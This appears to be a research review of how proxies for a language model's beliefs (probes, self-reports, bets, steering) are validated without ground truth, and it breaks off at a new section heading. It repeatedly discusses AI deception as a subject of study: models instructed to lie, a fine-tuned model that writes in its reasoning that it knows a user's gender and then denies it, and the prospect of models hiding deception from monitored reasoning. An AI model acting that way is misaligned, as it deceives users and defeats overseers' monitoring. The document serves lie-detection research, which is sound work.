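# Validating proxies for a language model's beliefs when there is no ground truth

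## What a belief proxy is and why it has no answer key

A belief proxy is a measurable quantity that researchers use in place of a language model's belief. Researchers cannot observe the latent belief, which is how strongly the model accepts a proposition. They infer it from patterns in the model's internal activations, its answers when asked what it believes, and its choices in tasks where the right choice depends on whether the proposition is true. Social scientists call such a latent quantity a construct, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes as a theoretical quantity that no one can measure directly and that is distinct from its measurements.

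Much of the interest in belief proxies comes from work on deception. A model that outputs a falsehood may be mistaken or lying, depending on what it believes. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the model believes it to be false. A model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green therefore lies only if it still believes otherwise. The false sentence "The Sun orbits the Earth" will serve as an example throughout.

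### From text to activations

A language model takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) illustrate this in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* with the prompt "New Orleans is in". The model converts each token into a list of numbers, a vector called an embedding, and passes the vectors through many layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network transforms each token's vector separately. The model computes its prediction from the last token's vector at the last layer, and a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. To produce longer text, the software picks a likely token, adds it to the prompt and runs the computation again.

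Activations are the numbers in these intermediate vectors, thousands of them per token in each layer. Information flows only from earlier words to later ones, so the vector at the first word of "The Sun orbits the Earth" cannot reflect the rest of the sentence. The vector at the last word can reflect the whole sentence, which makes it a sensible place to look for anything the model computes about whether the sentence is true.

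Pre-training adjusts a language model to give more probability to the token that actually came next in a large body of text, and later training favours outputs that people rate highly. Neither rewards belief as such. Some critics conclude that a sequence predictor cannot know or believe anything. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means of reaching it. They point out that evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet humans track the truth in some domains. Their reply shows only that a language model could have beliefs, and they accept that whether any given model does is an empirical question.

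### Linear probes

A probe is a separate, much smaller model that takes activations as its input and never sees the text. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced probes in 2016 to find out what information a simple classifier could recover from each layer of a network, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how later researchers turned the diagnostic into a safety monitor. A linear probe computes

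*s = w · h + b*

where *h* is the activation vector, *w* holds one weight for each of its numbers and *b* is a constant. The weights pick out a direction in the space of activations, and the score *s* records how far along that direction a sentence falls. A logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), turns the score into a number between 0 and 1.

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) use a typical method. They ran 800 true and 800 false statements through a model, recorded the activations at each statement's final token, put every activation feature on a common scale, and fitted the probe's weights by logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. They chose the layer by holding out each dataset in turn and testing on it. Other teams vary this method. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) also fits a simpler probe whose direction is the difference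 between the two classes' average activations, and *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) averages activations over nearly all the tokens of a response instead of using a single token.

The labels in Sturgeon and colleagues' recipe record whether each statement is true, not whether the model believes it. An output of 0.9 therefore means that the activations resemble those of statements labelled true. Interpreting it as the model being 90% confident requires a further argument.

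The usual measure of a probe's success is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose three true statements score 2.1, 0.8 and 0.3, and two false ones score 0.5 and −1.0. The probe ranks five of the six true–false pairs correctly, missing only the pair scored 0.3 and 0.5, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a probe can reach 1 with scores that make no sense as probabilities.

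*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 for earlier probes that detect strategic deception. The paper also reports recovering the truth from activations, but it presents this as a claim about what a probe can decode, not about what the model believes or uses. More generally, a high AUROC shows that the activations carry information about the labels, but the model may not use that information.

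### Reports and choices

An elicited report is what the model says when someone asks what it believes or how confident it is. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) ask the model about each proposition three times in neutral prompts, without pressure to lie. For yes-or-no propositions they add two indirect questions, and where the answers conflict they record that the model has no belief. Other researchers ask for a probability. The numbers models give don't always behave like probabilities, and *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites research in which models' reported credences broke basic axioms of probability. For example, a model would break them if it gave 0.1 to "The Sun orbits the Earth" and 0.7 to its negation, because the two numbers should add up to 1.

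Economists improve on simply asking people what they believe by paying them for accuracy. Under the Brier rule, a person who reports probability *x* receives 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if the proposition is true and 1 − *x*² if it is false. If their real degree of belief is *p*, their expected payment is *p*[1 − (1 − *x*)²] + (1 − *p*)(1 − *x*²). The derivative with respect to *x* is 2(*p* − *x*), so the expected payment is highest when they report their real degree of belief, *x* = *p*. Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that this method works for language models, since a model cannot receive the money and might not care about it.

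A model's choices are the remaining source of evidence. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) offered models bets that gain *r* points if an event occurs and lose one point if it does not. If the event has probability *p*, taking the bet has positive expected value when *pr* − (1 − *p*) > 0, or *p* > 1/(*r* + 1). A model that accepts at *r* = 9 and declines at *r* = 4 behaves as if it believed the probability was between 10% and 20%. Smolin and Wilder also used the same thresholds in practical decisions, such as whether to test a patient for chronic kidney disease.

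The stakes here are imaginary, like the Brier dollars, so the objection about money applies again. Results from weaker models give it some support, since these models often required a higher probability before acting when the decision was framed as a bet. Such effects had largely disappeared in the strongest models. Even then, a choice reflects preferences as well as belief, and a refusal may come from risk aversion.

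### What "belief" could mean for a model

On one view, a model has a belief if attributing that belief to it makes its behaviour predictable. On the other, a belief is a representation inside the model that marks a sentence as true or false and that the model uses to produce its output. Herrmann and Levinstein take the internal view for two practical reasons. Researchers can inspect and alter every number in a model, and in 2024 a model's behaviour seemed too limited to support much inference. The second reason is weaker now that Smolin and Wilder have collected 16 different outputs on each of hundreds of cases.

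They propose that a representation counts as belief-like to the degree that it meets four conditions.

Accuracy requires that the decoded beliefs be mostly right where the model ought to know the answer. For example, a probe should classify "Paris is the capital of France" as true. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable, but chose accuracy because it is easier to test and because true beliefs would help explain why models perform so well. The requirement may still seem to confuse belief with truth. Testing it also requires settled facts, for which truth nearly coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online.

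Coherence requires a model's answers to be logically consistent and to stay the same when a claim is rephrased. A model that accepts "the cup is to the right of the dog" should accept "the dog is to the left of the cup" to the same degree. Researchers can check this without knowing the facts, which makes it useful for open questions. But many things besides the model's beliefs are coherent, including what most people in the West think, so a proxy could pass the check while measuring one of those instead.

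Uniformity requires that one way of decoding work across subjects. For example, a direction that separates true from false claims about the locations of cities should also do so for claims about the sizes of numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein call this a pragmatic condition. A model could track truth with a different code for every topic, but researchers would then have trouble reading it.

The use condition requires the representation to guide what the model does. In the paper's example, a model advises someone going out in the rain to take an umbrella and not a newspaper. If a researcher shifts the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and the advice changes to the newspaper, the model was probably relying on that representation. This condition comes closest to separating belief from mere information, but it is hard to test in general because what a model does with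 a belief also depends on its aims, and a model trying to deceive would also make good use of true beliefs.

The choice between the two views affects what counts as an error. If a probe's result conflicts with all of the model's statements and actions, the probe may still be right if belief is internal, but it is wrong if belief is whatever predicts behaviour.

### Truth, belief and assertion

Researchers often merge three questions about a sentence: whether it is true, whether the model believes it, and whether the model says it. Ren and colleagues complain that developers present tests of factual accuracy as tests of honesty. Their paper defines accuracy as whether a model's beliefs match the truth, and honesty as whether its statements match its beliefs. For "The Sun orbits the Earth", the answers to the three questions can differ as follows.

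| Situation | Is it true? | Does the model believe it? | Does the model assert it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model trained only on ancient astronomy answers a sincere question | No | Yes | Yes |
| A model that knows modern astronomy misleads a user on instruction | No | No | Yes |
| The same model completes the phrase "Ptolemy taught that" | No | No | No, it only supplies the likely words |

The first two rows can produce identical transcripts. In the third, the model is right to give the words a high probability, but that probability is about what comes next in a text, not about the solar system. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) draws the corresponding distinction for people. Someone who asserts something presents themselves as believing it, but a pupil who reads a sentence aloud from a worksheet need not believe it. A probe could miss this distinction too, and Sturgeon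 and colleagues warn that theirs may track how likely a statement is to appear. The cells can also be hard to fill in. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) points out that a prompt meant to induce a lie can change the belief instead, and that role-play makes cases even less clear.

We can fill in the truth column from astronomy and, mostly, the assertion column from a transcript, but we have no comparable source for the belief column. Smith and colleagues argue that this is why the field lacks examples that anyone can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Building such examples on purpose has the same problem, because showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection, as Cooney and colleagues observe.

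Some researchers use a proxy to define belief. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) treats a probe's three possible outputs as belief, disbelief and suspended belief. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's default belief as the stance its ordinary assistant persona consistently takes when it has no incentive to lie. Such definitions make a procedure clear and repeatable, but they leave no way for the proxy to be wrong, and two of them may conflict. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes an earlier study in which a probe for accuracy was nearly at right angles to the direction behind a model's stated confidence. A belief may also involve more than its degree. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) reports that models can reach the same prediction from a record of outcomes as from a stated rate, but then respond differently to new evidence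 depending on which they were given.

### The parts of a proxy

A simple equation helps to keep the possible errors apart. For one proposition and one proxy,

*X = B + S + E*

In the equation *X* = *B* + *S* + *E*, *X* is the reading and *B* is the latent belief. *S* is the systematic error, which shifts every reading the same way, and *E* is the random error, which varies between readings and averages zero. The equation comes from the theory of testing people. Lancaster University's *Error score* gives it as observed score = true score + random error + systematic error.

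Suppose a model's belief that the Sun orbits the Earth is 0.05, but a probe reads 0.30 too high on average because the sentence is familiar from histories of science. Three readings might be 0.38, 0.31 and 0.36, which average 0.35. Taking more readings would not remove this error, because the average would stay near 0.35, seven times the actual belief. For this reason, Trochim, in *Measurement Error*, recommends combining several different measures, but adds that this works best when they do not share the same systematic errors.

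Which errors count as random depends on what the researcher varies across repeated measurements. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) lists sensitivity to the prompt among the sources of unreliability specific to language models. If a study uses a single wording, the effect of that wording belongs to *S*, whereas if it draws many wordings at random, the effect becomes part of *E* and averages out. A probe applied twice to the same activations gives the same score, so repeating the run exactly would suggest that there is no random error, even where a paraphrase would change the score considerably. The equation also assumes that *X* and *B* share a scale, so a researcher must convert raw probe scores, which have arbitrary units, before using it.

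Reliability is the share of a proxy's variance that comes from stable differences rather than random error, so it counts stable error along with belief. If belief (*B*), stable error (*S*) and random error (*E*) are unrelated across propositions and have variances of 1, 2 and 0.3, reliability is 3/3.3, or 0.91, but belief accounts for only 1/3.3, or 0.30, of the variance. *Classical Test Theory*, a course text, explains that a bias in an exam that persists across repetitions can become part of the "true score", and that high reliability does not remove it. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) treats random error as a problem of reliability and systematic error as a problem of validity, which is whether a score reflects the concept at all.

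Random error weakens the observed relationship between a proxy and anything else, an effect called attenuation. It can also make a noisy report look less informed than a steadier probe, as if the model were hiding what it knew. Errors-in-variables methods correct for random error. Systematic error makes a probe follow likelihood or topic instead of belief, and two proxies that share it agree for reasons unrelated to belief. Multitrait-multimethod designs and instrumental variables are attempts to address systematic error.

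Nobody has the values of *B* itself, so researchers substitute another label, usually factual truth, which makes the validation circular. For "The Sun orbits the Earth", that label is "false". If a model sincerely accepted the sentence and a probe correctly detected this, the probe's result would count as an error.

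## How probes are validated now

Researchers validate a probe mainly by testing it on sentences left out of its training, on new datasets and against control tasks, and by altering the model's activations to see whether its output changes. The first three tests measure what an outside classifier can decode from the activations, while the last tests whether the activations affect what the model does. Researchers can run all of these checks without knowing what the model believes, which makes them practical but limits what passing them can show.

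### Held-out items and new datasets

In a held-out test, researchers fit a probe on one part of a dataset and measure its accuracy or AUROC on the rest. They need the test because linear probes memorise easily. When the activations have more features than there are training sentences, a probe can usually separate any two groups of those sentences perfectly, even if the groups were assigned at random. Good performance on the held-out sentences means the activations carry information about the label that is not specific to the training sentences.

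Sentences from one dataset tend to share its quirks, though. Suppose its creators copied true statements from an encyclopedia and made false ones by swapping in obscure names. A probe that responded to rare names would do well on the held-out sentences too. A transfer test therefore applies the same probe, without retraining, to a dataset built differently. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested two early probing methods this way in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* and found that they "fail to generalize in very basic ways".

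Later probes have transferred better. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that simple linear probes can find consistent truth directions in capable models but not in weaker ones, and examines how these directions transfer to logically transformed statements and question answering. Sturgeon and colleagues trained their truth probe on plain text but needed it to work in chat, where formatting markers surround each message. On held-out statements in chat format, it reached an AUROC of 0.92 in Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 in Qwen 3 8B, close to the roughly 0.98 they took as the ceiling.

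This check can miss a shift in the scores, because AUROC depends only on their order. If the chat format lowered every score by 2, the AUROC would stay the same, but a cut-off chosen on plain text would classify many true statements as false. The result is therefore better evidence for comparing scores within the chat format than for comparing them between chat and plain text.

Transfer can also fail after a seemingly small change. In *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to detect whether a misleading hint had influenced a model's answer. They measured it by macro-F1, which averages per-class scores that penalise both missed cases and false alarms. The probe scored 0.920 on ordinary responses but 0.775 when the same model wrote a long reasoning trace first. A probe retrained on the longer responses reached 0.894, so most of the information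 was still there, but the original probe's weights no longer matched it.

A probe that transfers to a new dataset must be tracking something the two datasets share, but that may not be belief. For example, nearly everyone who knows that "The Sun orbits the Earth" is false would also find it odd to hear someone assert it. False sentences in a new astronomy dataset would also tend to sound odd, so a probe could transfer by tracking either property. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* acknowledges that its probes probably capture an overlap between factual truth and widely accepted human beliefs.

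A probe's failure is ambiguous as well, since a different kind of probe may find the information. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) tested whether probes could predict a model's final answer from its activations partway through its reasoning. Linear probes did little better than chance. Attention probes, which combine activations across tokens using learned weights, succeeded on a held-out set of 528 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and were also tested on 157 questions from GPQA-D, a harder science test. The information was in the reasoning trace, but no single token held it consistently.

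### Control tasks

A more powerful probe can detect more of what a model represents, but it can also learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the model's activations. John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to separate these possibilities. They studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from its activations. In the control task, each word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so "dog" might always have label 7. The model's activations should not encode labels that researchers invented afterwards, so a probe can do well only by learning which label goes with which word.

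Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on a control task with random labels. Suppose one probe gets 97% on parts of speech and 93% on the control task, while a simpler one gets 95% and 70%. The simpler probe is less accurate, but its selectivity is 25 points instead of 4, so its success is better evidence that the activations encode parts of speech.

Training a truth probe on random labels as a control adds almost nothing to an ordinary held-out test if every sentence gets its own label, because any probe's accuracy on held-out sentences will then be at chance. The control is informative only when the random labels attach to something that recurs, such as the city each sentence mentions. Even then, high selectivity (much higher accuracy on the real labels than on the random ones) is evidence against memorisation, but it does not show that the probe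 tracks truth rather than another property. A probe for plausibility would also have high selectivity, because random labels are unrelated to how familiar or plausible a sentence is.

A stronger control tests a specific alternative explanation. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) does this with text from a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between unseen states and emits a symbol at each step. An ideal observer who knows the rules can calculate the probability of each hidden state from the symbols so far. The "belief state" in the title is this observer's set of probabilities, not the language model's. For each sequence, the researchers fitted a linear regression from activations to belief states at 1,000 positions and tested it on 4,000 others, all after at least 15,000 tokens.

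The rival hypothesis was that the model represents only the probabilities of the next token. Two belief states can imply the same probabilities for the next token but different ones for later tokens, so the researchers checked whether the fit was better than next-token information alone would give. In one case it was no better, which they counted as the correct result. This is useful evidence that the control can come out negative. Researchers could test a truth probe in a similar way by comparing it with a predictor built from each sentence's likelihood.

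### Steering and ablation

A probe can predict its label perfectly from information that the model never uses. If later layers give almost no weight to the probe's direction, changing an activation along that direction will barely affect the output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists as an unsolved problem that probes detect correlations rather than causal variables.

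To test for use, researchers intervene. With *v* as a direction of length 1, they can add to the activations or remove the component along *v*:

*steering: h′ = h + αv*

*ablation: h′ = h − (v · h)v*

Here *α* sets the steering strength. If steering towards "true" makes the model answer yes to "Does the Sun orbit the Earth?", and steering along random directions at the same strength does not, the direction probably has some influence on the answer. In ablation, researchers remove the component and test whether the model gets worse at a task. A null result is hard to interpret because transformers can represent the same information in many places (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

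In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang (2025) found that models retract a wrong answer only when an internal signal, which the paper calls belief, marks the answer as incorrect. Steering this signal changed whether the model retracted, and steering it towards "incorrect" also encouraged further checking. However, the signal often disagreed with what the model appeared to know when Yang asked it factual questions. The steering result supports a link between the signal and retraction, but it does not show whether the signal or the factual questions give a measure closer to the latent belief.

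Steering can change the output for reasons other than belief. Barez and colleagues warn that an intervention may affect several features at once or work through a pathway that the model does not normally use. For example, steering towards "true" might make the model more agreeable. One check is to ask both "Does the Sun orbit the Earth?" and "Is it false that the Sun orbits the Earth?" A model that had come to accept that the Sun orbits the Earth should answer yes to the first and no to the second, while a merely agreeable one would answer yes to both.

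Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found a related gap when they steered models towards "unknown" on questions from PopQA, a factual dataset. On questions a model never got right, abstentions rose by 18 to 44 percentage points where its wrong answers varied, but by only 2 to 5 points where it repeated the same one. Steering changed whether a model answered much more than what it answered, and it rarely corrected a wrong answer, even when the model had produced the right one in another sample.

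Their main finding is that the best direction for reading a concept is usually not the best one for changing it. For example, suppose one activation feature equals *t + n*, where *t* is 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones, and *n* is variation due to sentence length. A second feature equals *n*. Subtracting the second from the first gives *t*, so the ideal probe has weights (1, −1). But true and false statements differ on average only in the first feature, so the difference between their means points along (1, 0). Steering along the probe's direction would also lower the second feature, which is unrelated to truth.

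Sadeghi and Becker compared a whole range of directions between these extremes, given by

*w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ*

where *Δμ* is the difference between the two class means, *Σ* records how activations vary within each class, and *I* is the identity matrix. A small *λ* adjusts heavily for the within-class variation, as the ideal probe does in the example. A large *λ* gives nearly the plain mean difference. They tested truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. So that no direction could win just by disturbing the model more, they set each push to change the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount.

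In all six combinations of model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for probing. The researchers also varied the layer, and the same separation appeared in 59 of 60 combinations. They caution that their results concern directions from this formula, not probes trained by logistic regression. Still, steering with one direction does not validate a different direction used for probing, and weak steering along a probe's direction does not prove that the model ignores the concept.

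### Testing the four conditions together

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (ACL 2026), Mendozza and Søgaard combined several of these checks. They tested decoder-only models, the usual left-to-right kind, against Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions. They trained linear probes, with controls, on the residual stream (the running vector to which each layer adds its output) and on individual attention heads (the parallel units that move information between tokens).

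| Condition | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Probes' sensitivity to truth | Strong in large models |
| Use | Steering along the probes' directions | Reliable changes in later behaviour |
| Coherence | Calibrated probes and tests across datasets | Moderate across models |
| Uniformity | Probes trained on diverse data | Truth directions consistent across domains |

The results were particularly encouraging for single attention heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that, on some standard philosophical accounts, language models can have attitudes to propositions. One such account is minimal functionalism, a version of the view that a state is a belief because of the role it plays.

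The evidence is stronger for some conditions than for others. The accuracy result has the same problem as other results that use factual truth as labels, and steering has the limits already described. Uniformity depends partly on how the researchers trained the probe. Fitting one direction to many subjects favours whatever those subjects have in common, which could be belief or general plausibility.

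Coherence can be tested without an answer key, so the moderate result on coherence may be the most informative, but it is ambiguous. If a probe gives "The Sun orbits the Earth" and its negation scores that add up to 0.8 instead of 1, the model's beliefs may be incoherent, or the probe may have measured one or both beliefs inaccurately. Repeating the test with several paraphrases would help distinguish these cases, because averaging the scores would tend to reduce random errors but not real incoherence.

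The four results would also be stronger evidence if a single direction at a single site satisfied every condition. Sadeghi and Becker give a reason to think that the direction that did best on accuracy would probably not do best on use.

### Labels from corrupted working

Hong and colleagues took their labels from an intervention instead of from correct answers. They studied whether a model's chain of thought, the working it writes out, reflects how it reaches its answer. In one task, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B multiplied two-digit numbers by the standard long method. For 62 × 79, a model should write the partial products 558 and 4,340, then add them to get 4,898.

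The researchers altered one partial product and let the model continue. If they changed 558 to 561, a model that was adding the numbers on the page would write 4,901, while one that was recalling the answer would still write 4,898. They altered each partial product in turn by a random nonzero amount between −9 and 9. They labelled the problem "tracked" if the model's total exactly matched the altered sum in either case, and "recalled" otherwise.

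These rules can mislabel a model. One that tried to add 561 and 4,340 but mistakenly wrote 4,911 would count as recalling, while one that followed only one of the two altered numbers would count as tracking. Still, the label depends on what the model does with an intermediate step, not on whether its answer is right.

Hong and colleagues then trained linear probes to predict the label from the activations just before the model writes the sum. Because such a probe might only detect easy problems, they compared its scores on problems where the model tracked its working but got the answer wrong with its scores on problems where the model recalled the right answer. A probe for correctness would score the recalled answers higher. The tracked but wrong answers scored higher on average, at 0.595 against 0.496 in Gemma and 0.585 against 0.340 in Qwen. This rules out a probe that follows correctness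 alone, although the gap in Gemma is small enough that correctness could still contribute.

They repeated the intervention after training models to make their written working agree with the probe. Such training might change what a model writes without changing how it calculates. However, among the multiplication problems that had moved towards agreement, the share where corrupted working changed the output rose from 29.0% to 72.0%, so the models had come to depend more on the numbers they wrote.

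Corruption labels establish that a model used a step, but not that it accepted the step, so the method would need adapting before researchers could learn much about belief from it. If a researcher inserted "The Sun orbits the Earth" into a model's working and its later calculations followed from that sentence, the model might still be reasoning from a premise it rejects, as people can.

### Reporting in six recent papers

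Six probe papers from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of what authors report. The sample is small and hand-picked, so it cannot be used to estimate rates for the whole field.

| Paper | Main validation evidence | Comparison across runs, methods or models |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Held-out accuracy of 0.83 to 0.91 | Three runs with different random seeds; pairs of tools agree on 65% to 96% of samples |
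| Sadeghi and Becker | Held-out AUROC and steering | Two held-out sets, bootstrap intervals and a second way of steering |
| Sturgeon and colleagues | AUROC of 0.92 and 0.99 in chat format | A probe for claims people believed in the past is nearly at right angles to the truth probe |
| *Reasoning Theater* | Held-out and transfer tests | Linear probes fail where attention probes succeed |
| *Probing the Geometry of Truth* | Transfer across logical forms and to question answering | Capable models compared with weaker ones |
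| Yang | Steering changes retraction | The belief signal often diverges from answers to factual questions |

None of these results measures the reliability of individual items, and none is adjusted for measurement error. The accuracy of 0.83 to 0.91 that Hong and colleagues call "reliability" is their probe's agreement with the training label, not its consistency across repeated measurements. Their three runs show how stable the overall averages are, but individual labels could still vary. For example, a probe could label 40 of 100 problems "tracked" in every run and choose a different 40 each time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data, also describe uncertainty about an average, not the error in any one score.

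The agreement figures should be compared with the agreement expected by chance. In a task where the model must identify an intermediate person or thing to answer a question, the linear probe agreed with a second tool on 86% to 92% of samples, but the probe labelled only 11% to 21% of samples positive. Two tools that each independently labelled 15% of samples positive would agree about 75% of the time (0.15² + 0.85²), mostly on negatives.

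For multiplication, the researchers compared the corruption test with a measure of how much the model attended to the partial products. The two methods agreed on 65% of samples in Qwen, but the corruption test labelled about 66% of those samples "tracked", so a method that labelled every sample "tracked" would have agreed with it about as often. The methods were also not fully independent, because the researchers had used corruption labels to choose which attention heads to measure. The highest agreement, 93% to 96%, came from the hint task, where the researchers acknowledge that they compared the probe with the behavioural label they had trained it on.

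Error in the probe also affects the paper's main results. Hong and colleagues scored how well each model's written working matched the probe's classification. The scores ranged from 0.448 to 0.759, where 1 is a perfect match. They note that imperfect tools could keep even a perfectly faithful model below 1. For example, if the two classes were equally common and the probe mislabelled 15% of each, such a model would score about 0.85. Hong and colleagues did not correct the published scores for this, so some of the apparent mismatch between what the models wrote and what they computed may come from the probe.

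## Substitute labels and circular validation

Researchers usually use factual truth as the substitute for a belief label, but they also use instructions to lie, statements in the model's chain of thought, answers that stay the same across prompts, and beliefs they have tried to implant by fine-tuning. Each of these matches the latent belief in some conditions but not in others.

### Factual truth

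Truth labels are popular because anyone can check them, but they don't match the model's beliefs where the model is mistaken or has no opinion. If a model believes the truth about 90 of 100 yes-or-no statements and a falsehood about the other 10, truth labels will misstate its beliefs about those 10.

| Probe | Score against truth labels | Match with the model's beliefs | False beliefs read correctly |
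|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks truth | 100% | 90% | 0 of 10 |
| Tracks belief perfectly | 90% | 100% | 10 of 10 |

A researcher who keeps the higher-scoring probe will keep the wrong one. Testing on more statements won't help, because the problem is in the labels.

A probe could do better than the model whose activations it uses. Levinstein and Herrmann explain how with the example of an investor whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. The investor forecasts well by reversing the uncle's advice, so the forecasts depend entirely on that advice but are not what the uncle believes.

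The usual precaution is to test only on facts the model almost certainly knows. This makes truth a better label for belief, but it also removes the false beliefs, the only cases where the two probes in the table differ. If the model believed the truth about 99 of 100 statements, the belief probe would score 99% and the truth probe 100%, and the test would barely distinguish them. Researchers also have to leave out statements they cannot label with confidence, such as "France is hexagonal". On the statements that remain, a probe may track "true and contains no negation" instead of truth.

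Levinstein and Herrmann tested for that property in LLaMA 30B, using small neural networks as probes. At the model's last layer, a probe trained on other subjects classified 82.6% of scientific statements correctly, but only 40.8% of negated ones such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". A probe that ignored "not" would have scored about 17% on the negated statements, so the word affected the probes' classifications but didn't reliably reverse them. Adding the original scientific statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated scientific statements only to 52.6%.

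In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) argue that truth probes rest on three flawed assumptions. One is that a statement's truth can stand in for a model's knowledge. Their example is "The city of Bissau is in Congo", which is false, but a model that never encountered Bissau in training has no view either way. A probe with only two classes must still put the sentence in one of them, and a score of 0.5 could mean that the model is uncertain or that the probe is uninformative. The other two assumptions are that truth and falsehood are opposite ends of one axis and that the signal is located at a sentence's last token.

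Their remedy is a probe called sAwMIL, which has three classes: true, false and neither. It treats a statement as a bag of token activations, only a few of which carry the signal. A first classifier finds the most informative tokens. The highest-scoring ones become positive examples if they come from the part that completes the claim, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia", and a second classifier learns from them. The researchers train one such probe per class and combine the three into probabilities. Finally, conformal prediction turns the scores into a set of labels that contains the correct one with at least a chosen probability, such as 90%, and a set with two labels signals uncertainty.

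Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested 16 open models. For the "neither" class, they used statements with invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Common probes did not give a reliable direction that transferred between settings, and they sometimes did worse than asking the model. Truth and falsehood were not symmetric in the activations, and "neither" had its own signal.

The remedy handles a model's ignorance better than its errors. Invented cities test ignorance well because no model can have learned where they are. But the labels for real cities still come from the map. The conformal guarantee also depends on the map, because the 90% is how often the sets contain the map's answer, whatever the model believes.

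### Instructions to lie

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by telling a model to lie about something it knows. Cooney and colleagues built a test called Varied Deception from trivia questions. They gave each question to a model twice, once with standing instructions that encouraged honesty and once with standing instructions that encouraged lying, drawn from a set of 64 of each kind. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, which they took as evidence that it believed the right answer. The label "lie" is therefore correct only if the model still believes that answer when it is encouraged to lie.

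Smith, Chughtai and Nanda describe three problems with labels of this kind. The first is that misleading behaviour comes in levels. A stick insect deceives predators without having beliefs about them, and a model may similarly have learned to output a false sentence in response to a trigger. A researcher cannot tell from a false output alone which level of behaviour produced it.

The second problem is role-play. In one scenario from the MASK benchmark, the model guards secret documents and the President asks whether they are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely said they were, but it surrounded its answer with stage directions about its posture and steady voice, as if writing fiction. MASK would count the answer as dishonest. Smith and colleagues asked several models whether they would expect to see such instructions in real use, and the larger, newer ones mostly found MASK's scenarios unconvincing.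 They acknowledge that the question may have drawn the models' attention to the artificiality.

A prompt can also change the model's belief. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another developer's model. It kept claiming to be Qwen until they questioned it at length with convincing evidence or used prompts that resembled jailbreaks. When they wrote "Pretend you are Qwen" instead, it dropped the identity as soon as they told it to stop role-playing. They take this difference as evidence that the first prompt changed what Gemini believed, not just what it said. If they are right, "I am Qwen" was a sincere mistake, and a dataset that labelled it a lie would count a correct belief probe as wrong.

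Another weakness of instructed lying is that the instruction that determines the label also shapes the text. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, studied this problem in data for testing AI judges, which are models that grade other models' outputs. In five public datasets, predictors that used only surface features such as length recovered 55% to 67% of the labels, compared with 50% for random guessing. One dataset's creators had tried to prevent this by ensuring that the preferred answer was never the longer one, but choosing the shorter answer was then correct on 59.7% of pairs.

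The same could happen with belief probes, which Chen and colleagues did not study. If models hedge more when following an instruction to lie, a probe could score well by detecting hedging. Researchers could gauge how serious this is by training a predictor on surface features of the text alone and reporting its score beside the probe's.

### Chain-of-thought statements

A reasoning model's belief sometimes appears in its written reasoning. Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned a model to treat every user as female and to deny knowing the user's gender. When asked directly about the user's gender, the model wrote in its reasoning that it knew the user was female and should deny this, but its visible answer was that it had no information about it.

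Chain-of-thought labels are more explicit than most, but they have two weaknesses. The written reasoning may not reflect the computation that produced the answer, and a model may deceive without writing anything about it. Smith and colleagues point out that these labels count every unwritten deception as honest. Suppose a model deceives 100 times and mentions it in its reasoning in 60 of those cases. A detector that flags only those 60 gets a perfect score, although it misses 40 deceptions. Smith and colleagues add that future models may have more incentive and more ability to keep deception out of their written reasoning.

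### Answers that stay the same

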